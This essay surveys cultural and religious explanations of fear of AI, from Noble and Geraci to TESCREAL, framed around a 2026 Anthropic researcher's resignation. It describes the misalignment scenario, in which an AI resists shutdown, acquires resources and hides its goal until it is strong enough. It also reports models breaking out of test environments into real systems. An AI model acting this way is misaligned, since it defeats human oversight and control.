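# Western pessimism about artificial intelligence and its critics: cultural and religious readings of AI fears

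## What is being disputed, and the ideas needed to follow it

People now study and argue about fear of artificial intelligence (AI) as a subject separate from the technology. Some AI researchers and company heads warn that future systems could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless. Various scholars, theologians and commentators think these warnings reveal more about the people who give them than about AI. They see the warnings as expressing Christian ideas about the end of the world, a dread of death, or old tales in which a creation turns on its maker. Such a *cultural reading* explains fear of AI by the culture, religion or psychology of the fearful, not by the properties of AI systems. Some Chinese philosophers go further and call the alarm Western, saying that their own traditions give less cause for it, though others in China think the danger is real. Critics of cultural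 readings object that anyone can explain a person's fear this way without examining AI systems.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

The argument is years old, but it reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the American company behind the chatbot Claude. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and then at Anthropic. In Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the Associated Press quoted his charge that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and reported that he reached more than 100 million people overnight.

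In the most repeated sentence of his posts, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He added that they admit this more freely in private than to the press. Two people still employed at Anthropic backed him the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and conceded that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system. Samuel Marks, who leads oversight research there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

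Hubinger also called the risk from current models "low", according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an AFP report in The Korea Times. The 10% is his personal estimate, although the newspaper's summary box presented it as Anthropic's.

Nick Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) lists earlier alarms of the same kind. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so he could speak about the danger. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing development. By September, though, circumstances had changed. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments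 and got into real computer systems without permission. Voters had also turned against data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lichtenberg cites, 64% did not think building them rapidly was a good thing.

The public could do little to check what Coxon and his colleagues said. Axios urged its readers to take the warnings seriously but admitted that they were "impossible to validate or appraise". When people have mainly testimony to go on, they ask about the people giving it, and that is roughly what happened next.

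Many asked whether money was a motive. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called the affair a "psy op". Tom Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, explained the suspicion behind the phrase, which is that frightening talk excites investors and leads to regulation that only the richest firms can afford to follow. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he quit two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, but this does not rule out a financial motive for the companies.

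Others saw religious themes in the debate. Three days after the resignation, the historian Nils Gilman (2026) wrote in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Silicon Valley was unknowingly repeating what the political philosopher Eric Voegelin had found in Marxism and fascism, an attempt to move the last judgement from eternity into history and set a date for it. George Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, complained of "a toxic mixture of eschatological hysteria and Luddism", Luddism being hostility to new machines. The Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) presented AI as the latest boogeyman of a doomsday cult. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026), a late-October column on the word "doomsday", treated the warnings as the latest case of one of humanity's oldest cries. In February, Russell Johnson (2026), in *The Grim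 Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, had already likened AI doomsayers to religious prophets who both threaten destruction and promise salvation.

### Three questions in one quarrel

It helps to pull apart three things that these writers tend to argue about all at once:

- Why do people fear AI?
- Are they right to?
- What does their fear do to politics?

A cultural reading tries to explain why people fear AI. Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question, but writers can slip quickly from one to the other. Even Philip Ball, a careful writer, does this in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that the AI industry has trained the public to be credulous, drawing on "a long cultural history of narratives about 'intelligent machines'" and on a myth of the lone genius. He then says that the real answer to people like Coxon is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing".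 But his title forecasts that AI won't kill us all, which is a claim about probabilities.

Ball has a point, because if the public believes in the danger mostly because insiders vouch for it, then an explanation of why insiders sound so convincing is a reason to discount their word. But that explanation doesn't weaken an argument that readers could check without trusting insiders. There is a separate literature on how far an account of a belief's origin can count against the belief, and much of the later dispute depends on that question.

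Some scepticism concerns the danger itself. The broadcaster Timandra Harkness, writing in UnHerd (2026), thinks that a species which has survived plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs would probably survive even a superintelligent AI, and that governments would do better to repair fragile power grids and airports. One could object that a superintelligent AI might try to outwit people, as no plague ever did, but the disagreement would still be about what AI could do. The political scientist John Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) falls between this kind of argument and a cultural reading of the fear. It lists confident predictions of ruin made after each world war, and Hans Morgenthau's view in 1979 that nuclear war was inevitable. A poor record is some evidence against the next prediction by the same sort of expert, but it is weaker than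 it looks, because the causes differ from case to case and a correct prediction of human extinction would leave nobody to record it.

A cultural reading can also support more worry. Sasha Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, borrows from Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote after Hiroshima about a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. People can know that a chain of events might kill everyone and still not feel it as real. On Mudd's account, people's psychology leads them to fear loss of control over AI too little. Pitcher and Mudd both explain attitudes to AI by the psychology of those who hold them, but they reach opposite conclusions.

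Whether AI is dangerous and how people describe its risks are separate questions, as a British debate on AI and religion illustrates. According to The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, said that her concern was how people describe the risks, not whether AI is dangerous. Steven Croft, the former Bishop of Oxford, replied that the risks deserve far more attention, whatever religious language has become mixed up with them. The two positions, as reported, seem compatible, although the newspaper presents them as a division.

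Politicians responded quickly. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the United States has a federal AI regulator. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had already introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent systems the day before Coxon resigned. The concern also reached churches. In *AI Has a God Problem*, Tim Higgins (2026) describes meeting a Baptist pastor in South Carolina who hears more anxiety about AI from his congregation than about wars or the economy.

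People disagree about whether any of this is healthy. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), thinks that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but thinks the talk serves the industry anyway. Tyler Johnston, in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), sees industry money and influence behind the campaign *against* the warnings. Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), points out that several company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Both charges of self-interest could be true whether AI is deadly or harmless. Lichtenberg makes a similar point about popularity, using Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep meeting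 it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 100 million readers are not evidence for or against him.

### The terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes a future in which people survive but are powerless and dependent on machines. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, which Alexander cites, over half gave at least a 10% chance to a similar outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

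*Superintelligence* means an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. A pocket calculator does not qualify because it outperforms people only at arithmetic. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A *misaligned* system pursues something else, and it can do so without malice or even consciousness.

The *technical case* is the argument that advanced AI is dangerous because of how companies build, train and deploy it. Its proponents argue that greater capability does not bring better goals, and that training can leave a system with a goal nobody intended. Almost any goal would give a capable system reason to stop people from switching it off, to gather resources, and to hide its goal until it no longer needs to. If the system is also more capable than its overseers, they may find out too late to do anything.

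Seymour summarizes this reasoning fairly but rejects it, arguing that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat. This objection addresses the technical argument directly, and whether it is correct does not depend on whether the Book of Revelation influenced fears about AI.

*Eschatology* is religious teaching about last things: death, judgement and the end of the world. Roughly four in ten adults in the United States believe they are living in the end times, according to a Pew survey cited in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*. *Apocalypse* comes from a Greek word for revelation. In religion it means the revealed end of the present order, when God finally separates good from evil and a new world begins. In everyday English it means only the destruction. "In the ancient world, apocalyptic is not negative," Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature,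 told the reporter Krysta Fauria (2025) in *AI apocalypse?*. Jewish and Christian writers composed apocalypses to encourage people under persecution. Anyone who calls Coxon's warning apocalyptic should therefore say which sense they mean, because the warning is of a world with no people left in it and lacks the hope of the religious sense.

### Which pessimism, and whose

"Pessimism about AI" covers several largely unrelated fears. Church Times' *Bloomers, gloomers, and doomers* (2023) reports that at a London conference on AI and faith, the entrepreneur Nick Chatrath passed on a rough division of people into optimistic "bloomers", pessimistic "gloomers", and "doomers" who expect an apocalypse. The gloomers need dividing further.

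Coxon and Hubinger voiced the fear of extinction. A more ordinary fear is loss of work, which requires only a machine that does a job well enough and costs less than the person doing it, not a superintelligent one. Mudd notices that the end of work also appears in Silicon Valley's picture of paradise. A third fear is loss of human standing, in which people survive AI but think less of themselves. The philosopher in Fortune's *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* (2023) used "existential" in this sense, which differs from the one defined above. A fourth fear is moral decline. In Patheos' *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), the blogger's "big concern" is "that humans will treat the work of their hands as divine", which is the old charge of idolatry. He is not much worried that AI will wake up and rebel.

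A reading that fits one of these fears may fit the others badly. Extinction fears may descend from the Last Judgement, but a translator's worry about next year's income probably does not. A poll that asks people whether AI makes them "concerned" will lump all four together, which is a serious problem when comparing whole countries.

"Western" is also a loose term. In this dispute it mostly means North American and European writing in English. The companies at the centre of the Coxon affair are American, and the replies to him came largely from American, British and Irish outlets. So most people who call the fear a myth are as Western as the people who feel it.

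Critics also read AI optimism in cultural and religious terms. Sam Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, compares Musk's prediction that "money won't matter in 2036" to a preacher's description of the lion lying down with the lamb. Rebecca Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, calls the builders of AI worshippers of machines, in an essay that treats Coxon's warning as urgent. If resembling a religious belief is enough to discredit a forecast, it discredits Musk's as well as Coxon's. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* and himself religious, accepts this. He told Gilman that people expect AI either to make them immortal or to kill them all, with "nothing in between, which seems kind of silly to me".

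## The view that AI doom is a secular form of religious apocalypse

Scholars of religion found roughly the same two outcomes as Kelly, immortality and death, in writing about AI, and they found immortality first. The reading that commentators now apply to people like Coxon grew out of studies of AI's enthusiasts, and evidence about someone who promises paradise may not apply to someone who wants to stop the whole project.

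### Noble and Geraci on the promise of salvation

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David F. Noble traced Western enthusiasm for machines back about a thousand years and found two religious ideas behind it: that the apocalypse was near, and that growing knowledge could help win back what humanity lost in Eden. Scialabba's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan* contrasted the book with a famous 1896 history that described science and theology as at war.

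Noble argues that technology and religion "have evolved together", so that religious belief still pervades engineering. He means this literally. In a passage that The Frailest Thing's *The Religion of Technology* (2011) reproduces, he denies that he is merely comparing technology to religion, or calling it "a new (secular) religion" with its own clergy and articles of faith. Writers who cite Noble to call AI a secular religion therefore attribute to him a claim he declined to make.

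One of Noble's chapters, "The Immortal Mind", is about AI. According to The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, he found that AI researchers had often wanted a godlike, disembodied intelligence as a step towards living forever. He found this wish in figures from the logician George Boole to the roboticist Hans Moravec.

Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* suggests that Noble had the order backwards. In its account, people wanted better tools anyway, but in a Christian culture they had to show that true religion approved, or others would suspect them of worldliness and even magic. This seems plausible for a medieval inventor. It works less well for Silicon Valley, where nobody needs religious approval to raise money and religion is "a dirty word", according to Epstein's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*.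 But Noble's own thesis is also harder to defend there, since it has to explain how religious belief still drives people who reject it.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, took up the recent end of the story. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, listed three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism:

- alienation within the present world
- desire for a heavenly new world
- the transformation of human beings, so that they can live in that world in purified bodies

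He found all three in popular science books by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) gives the details. In these books, people are alienated because the mind is what matters and the body holds it back. People learn slowly, forget quickly and then die, and Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death. The new world arrives when machines become far more intelligent than people and spread through space, turning dead matter into thinking matter. People join them by *uploading*, which means copying a mind from the brain into a computer, where it can live forever as software. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect to resurrect the dead by simulating them closely enough.

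In ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation and 4 Ezra, God has decided all this in advance. Moravec and Kurzweil give that role to evolution, which they say moves inevitably towards the same end.

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, point to a more specific match, a shared sequence of two stages. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem. In the AI books, a technological paradise on earth comes before the end of biological life. A shared sequence is better evidence of borrowing than a shared hope of happiness, which people could easily reach on their own.

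This is hard to dispute as a description of Moravec and Kurzweil. Kurzweil called the work a "spiritual quest" and wrote that a new religion was needed. Geraci admits that it fits other authors less well. Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to add computers to their brains rather than leave their bodies.

But the books Geraci analyzes, by Moravec and Kurzweil, are cheerful. Moravec thought that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that manufacturers would soon stop making it. In Geraci's account, the people who imagine the new world going wrong are mainly novelists, such as Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow. So his analysis doesn't yet cover people who expect AI to kill everyone.

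Geraci also avoids treating the resemblance as a refutation. He thinks the promises deserve study "whether or not they are plausible", because they affect which research gets money and the public should know what reasons it is accepting. He comes closer to a verdict in a later piece. Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, says that the parallels do call the predictions into question, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He then adds that Kurzweil and Moravec can point to actual technological achievements. (Whether a religious ancestry discredits a modern idea at all is an older dispute, in which the philosophers Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg took opposite sides.)

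### Thelot's six stages, tried on a scenario

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to the pessimists. She cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events and describes six stages that she finds in most *millenarian* stories, meaning stories in which a catastrophe clears the way for a perfect age. She draws a much stronger conclusion than Geraci: because AI fears resemble these stories, the warnings should matter less to policymakers and are "more interesting as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

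Thelot fills in the six stages for AI herself, so it is worth trying them on a scenario that somebody else wrote. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the technical case as a scenario in five steps:

1. People find it hard to specify what they really want from an AI system. King Midas had this problem when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat.
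2. Whatever its final goal, the system has reason to stay in operation and acquire resources.
3. It may learn to improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes the next one easier, and it soon far exceeds human ability.
4. People notice that it isn't doing what they intended. They try to switch it off or change its goals, and it resists.
5. By now it can anticipate and counter whatever they try, so they cannot regain control.

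Here is how the stages compare.

| Stage | Thelot's version for AI | The misalignment scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | Human bodies and minds are flawed | Missing: the trouble starts with a badly specified goal, however good or bad the world is |
| Prophecy | AI will free people from their mortal bodies | A warning, with no promise attached |
| Tribulation | People lose jobs and society is upended | Missing: people could lose control without any of this |
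| Existential risk | Misaligned superintelligence could end humanity | Present, and the whole point |
| Intervention | An AI researcher solves the alignment problem | Missing: people try to intervene and fail |
| Utopia | Abundance and digital immortality | Missing |

Of the religious elements Thelot lists, only existential risk properly fits the AI doom scenario. The scenario is a prophecy in the sense that any warning is, including a flood forecast. Thelot completes the parallel by combining the extinction threat described by pessimists with the flawed body, promised release and paradise described by optimists.

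The scenario also lacks moral judgement. At the Last Judgement God evaluates each soul, and the tribulation in Thelot's template usually leaves only the worthy. A misaligned AI would kill its builders and critics alike, regardless of what they had done. Thelot's answer to her question "Who gets to be saved?" is about who could afford to upload their minds, which is a problem with the optimists' paradise. Her comparison with the Antichrist works better, since he misleads humanity and gathers power, much as a misaligned AI might pretend to be harmless until it was strong enough. But their motives differ, because the AI in the argument has nothing against anyone and hides its goal so that people won't switch it off.

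Thelot could answer that people believe in whole pictures rather than numbered arguments, and there is some support for that. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Ozy Brennan, a writer who belongs to one of the communities most worried about AI, says many AI safety advocates think AI will be able either to kill everyone or to let people live as "immortal superbeings". The six stages fit fairly well for someone who believes in both possibilities.

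But there is still a large difference, because the people who warn about AI mostly want to prevent the cataclysm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, insists that "only law can prevent extinction", as Religion News Service reports. Thelot says that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary" if paradise is to come, but someone who believed this would have no reason to ask for a law against it.

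### Singler's fieldwork on hope and despair

Comparing texts reveals little about the people who read and write them. Beth Singler, who took part in the British debate on AI and religion, studied two groups of these people directly and published the results in 2019.

The first was a two-day conference at a British university for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. No more than about 60 people came, mostly young white men studying philosophy or the sciences, and Singler joined the discussions as a newcomer. The second was LessWrong, a web forum founded by Yudkowsky, whose members try to improve their reasoning and often discuss AI. She mostly read the forum without posting.

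At the conference, Singler found what she calls *existential hope*. One speaker wanted to phase out suffering, partly by modifying people to be happier from birth. Others discussed leaving Earth in some form that might no longer be human. To Singler, their search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded a lot like talk about God. When she said so to a group of them, they strongly denied it.

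Her example of *existential despair* comes from LessWrong, where in 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligent AI, built to end suffering, would have reason to punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped build it. It could even recreate the dead as simulations and torment them. By this logic, anyone who read the argument was at risk, so people named it Roko's Basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills those who see it. Yudkowsky banned the subject and said the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Forum members noticed the religious pattern themselves, and some said they had met the same idea in Sunday school.

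According to Geraci and Robinson, Singler concludes that both the hope and the fear are rooted in anxiety. The hopeful are anxious about suffering and death as they are now. To explain the fear, Singler adapts the anthropologist Mary Douglas's description of dirt as "matter out of place". She suggests that AI disturbs people as "mind out of place", because they perceive a mind where they don't expect one. She also thinks that both groups act as prophets usually do, criticizing the present and telling people how to behave. She doesn't try to judge whether their forecasts are correct.

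The groups were similar in age, sex and education, but neither was a random sample of people who worry about AI, so the finding may not apply to such people in general. A 2016 survey of LessWrong, which Singler cites, found that 84% of those who answered had no religious views, while 30% came from families without religion. This fits the idea that they carried religious patterns out of childhood, though the same is probably true of many atheists who never think about AI.

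The Basilisk is also an awkward example, because the judgement and damnation that make it the most religious idea in the subject are missing from the misalignment scenario that people usually fear. Roko imagined an AI that cares a great deal about human welfare and keeps track of who helped, whereas the misaligned system in the standard argument would not care who had helped. Epstein ranks the Basilisk above an actual AI church as an attempt to organize belief around fear of an artificial god, although he describes only one forum post, the stir it caused and a ban.

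### TESCREAL and the charge of a secular religion

Both of Singler's groups appear in a larger grouping that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres named in 2023. They call it TESCREAL. The letters, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells out on the website of Gebru's research institute, stand for:

- *Transhumanism*
- *Extropianism*, a community of the 1990s that discussed mind uploading and civilization on many planets
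- *Singularitarianism*, the belief that it would be good for AI to surpass human intelligence and that people should help this to happen
- *Cosmism*, which looks forward to humans merging with technology
- *Rationalist ideology*, meaning the ideas of the community around LessWrong
- *Effective altruism*, which tries to work out by reasoning how to do the most good
- *Longtermism*, which treats improving the far future as a key moral priority

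Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas motivate much of the race to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that would perform well across a wide range of tasks, as people do. They also argue that the ideas have roots in eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist. Earlier scholarship had neglected race, and Ali criticized Geraci for this in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*. The introduction Geraci wrote with Robinson warmly praises Ali's criticism.

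Torres also calls TESCREAL a secular religion. Torres left the evangelical Christianity of their childhood, found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", and later left transhumanism too. In Religion News Service's account, Torres compares the singularity, the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, to the Rapture. They compare the freezing of dead bodies for later revival to the resurrection. TESCREAL also has links to AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, and many of Anthropic's founders had ties to effective altruism.

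Torres calls belief in AI a religion but thinks the danger is real. They criticize the paradise it promises, believing that any attempt to realize this utopia will end in human extinction, and that even the best outcome of the race to AGI leaves our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". In Truthdig, Torres separates a *descriptive* eschatology, the claim that digital beings will inevitably replace us, from a *normative* one, the claim that they should. The computer scientist Richard Sutton holds both, since he calls succession to AI inevitable and says we should embrace it. Torres wants people to resist with the urgency they would bring to an approaching asteroid.

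By these definitions, someone who wants a law to stop superintelligence rejects the inevitability and, at least for now, the replacement. Torres replies that Yudkowsky and his opponents differ mainly about timing. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice humanity for "god-like" successors who cared about each other and were having fun, if that were the only way to get them. Yudkowsky added that this is not the choice people face. Brennan rejects Torres's whole portrayal of Yudkowsky and calls him "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met".

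Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, makes the religious comparison even more literally. He told Religion News Service that this belief has more influence than most of the world's religions. In an essay, he describes Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who registered a church for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski closed it in 2021, and when he revived it in 2023 he said a couple of thousand people were joining him. Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, who said of the Christian resurrection and the singularity that "in my mind they're the same thing". These are real cases of religious belief about AI, but they are small, and the believers look forward to the future they expect.

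Defenders of the grouped movements say that TESCREAL is too loose to explain much. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative at all. Torres also includes *effective accelerationism*, a movement whose supporters want AI developed as fast as possible and which began partly as mockery of effective altruism. Brennan points out that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who favours acceleration, expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas AI safety advocates think it could kill everyone. "That seems like an important disagreement to me," Brennan told Religion News Service. In the same article, the philosopher Seth Lazar called the TESCREAL idea "highly polemical" and said it ignores other strands in the history of AI.

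The objection is a good one when applied to fear of AI. If a category contains both people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up, belonging to it can't explain why someone wants to stop it. It could still explain something the two camps share, such as the habit of thinking about AI on the scale of civilizations. Even Brennan, joking that Lutherans hate nobody so much as a different kind of Lutheran, concedes that the camps resemble each other.

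People also use the religious comparison to attack their opponents. In 2026 a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Andreessen responded the same day by blaming the preachers of an "apocalypse cult" for their followers' violence, although safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, had overwhelmingly condemned the attack.

Suzanne van Geuns, who teaches religious studies at the University of Wisconsin, thinks this is the wrong use for the idea. In *Beginning the intelligence age*, published in The Immanent Frame in August 2026 as part of a forum on AI and the study of religion, she writes that "secular religion" is "not a gotcha but a guidepost". She says Torres's use of the phrase amounts to an accusation of fake secularity, and that scholars of religion learn early that trying to rescue dupes usually hides more than it reveals. She also doubts that a link with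 eugenics is simply discrediting, because eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century.

Van Geuns would use the phrase to decide where to look, which is wherever people expect miracles from a coming age. Altman, for example, describes the society of earlier generations as "scaffolding" for progress. On her reading, this hands everyone's accumulated knowledge to a few companies as raw material for systems they own and rent out by subscription. Someone could check this claim about property without deciding whether anyone in Silicon Valley is secretly religious. Nearly all her examples are optimists, starting with Andreessen, whose manifesto is full of sentences that begin "We believe".

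Her fellow contributors J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen are less restrained in *Digital intervention*, their introduction to the forum in The Immanent Frame. They ask what the singularity is "if not an apocalyptic fantasy about a messianic robot God", and say that the mythic picture of a robot god diverts the conversation about AI's risks from subjects such as the growth of corporate power.

### Does talk of doom distract from present harms?

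Critics who call warnings of AI doom religious often also say that they distract people from present risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses risk, gives two examples from 2023. An editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". A week later, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who said that the warnings "sound closer to a religion than research" and that their proponents were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of others. The two charges are independent, since a sober and correct warning could distract people and a religious one might not.

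*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) restates the charge, quoting Meredith Whittaker's remark that "AI is already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance and the concentration of power. It also argues that there had been no sign of strategic misalignment in sixty years. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced, in the summer of 2026, that models broke out of their test environments.

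Swoboda and colleagues examine each part of the distraction argument, in which critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and draws the attention of companies and politicians towards the future. They reply that these developments may have other causes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. They add that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

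Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the charge in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

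In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second study introduced ratings of how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and the third used all three measures. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, participants who had just read about extinction should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

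The doom headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms mostly held steady or rose. Ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study and by 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third study was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

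In the second study, however, people who had read the doom headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi then ran the larger third study, partly to replicate the earlier ones, and estimated a rise of 0.11 points instead, which could easily be due to chance.

Reading five headlines about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or job losses, at least immediately afterward. The experiment is weaker evidence about how attention is divided, because participants could rate both kinds of harm highly without having to choose between them. A legislature has limited days in session, and a foundation that funds research on superintelligence cannot spend the same money on discrimination in hiring.

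*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, takes much the same view. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. Scott and Klassen's complaint about corporate power concerns institutions, so testing it would require comparing budgets and legislative bills rather than survey answers.

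## The view that fear of AI comes from stories about creations that rebel

Very few Americans have read 4 Ezra, but most have probably seen a film in which machines turn on people. In a 2016 CBS News survey, which *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites, only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. This suggests a simpler cultural reading than the religious one, namely that people in the West expect a machine revolt because they grew up on stories about it. Asia Times gives much of the credit to the science fiction of the 1980s. Other writers go back to the golem, *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*

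### What the makers did wrong

In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with holy words. In the best-known version, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague makes one to protect the city's Jews. It obeys him until, one Friday, he forgets to take the name of God out of its mouth before the Sabbath. It then rampages until he removes the name. *Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020) describes the golem as a man-made "machine" that gains a mind of its own. In the Prague story, however, the rabbi's forgetfulness is enough to cause the damage, even if the golem has little mind of its own.

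In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein builds a living creature and runs away in disgust when it opens its eyes. The creature learns to speak and looks for company, but its appearance horrifies people. It kills Victor's young brother and then asks Victor for a mate. Victor begins to make one but destroys it because he fears the pair would breed a "race of devils", as Interalia Magazine's *AI and the idea of the human* recounts. The creature then murders Victor's closest friend and his bride. It blames its crimes on misery, and many readers agree that Victor's real mistake was to abandon it.

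Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". Its robots are artificial people made of flesh. A factory sells them in huge numbers as cheap labour, and governments buy them as soldiers. A scientist at the factory secretly alters some of them to be more like humans. The robots rise up and kill every human except one builder.

Rabbi Loew was careless with the golem, but Victor neglected his creature and Čapek's factory owners enslaved their robots. The creature and the robots have a grievance, so a reader can take either story as advice to treat one's creations better. The misalignment scenario can't be read that way, because the AI in it isn't angry with anyone. The scenario is closer to the golem story, and closer still to "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

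Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used that story to warn about machines. He wrote that a machine set to win a game will pursue victory and ignore everything except the rules. Urbanomic's *Cultivating Intelligence* describes the present concern with "value alignment" as a restatement of his warning. The old tale did enter the technical discussion in this case, although Wiener could have made the same point about game-playing machines without it.

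Western stories about artificial beings are also more varied than this reading suggests. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* begins with the golden handmaidens in the *Iliad*, who help the lame god Hephaestus move around his forge and never rebel. In John W. Campbell's *The Machine*, which *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) summarizes, people come to worship the machine that looks after them, and it leaves the planet so that they learn to live independently. National Affairs' *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools* draws even on the golem, along with two other creatures of Jewish legend, for advice that includes encouraging the development of machines.

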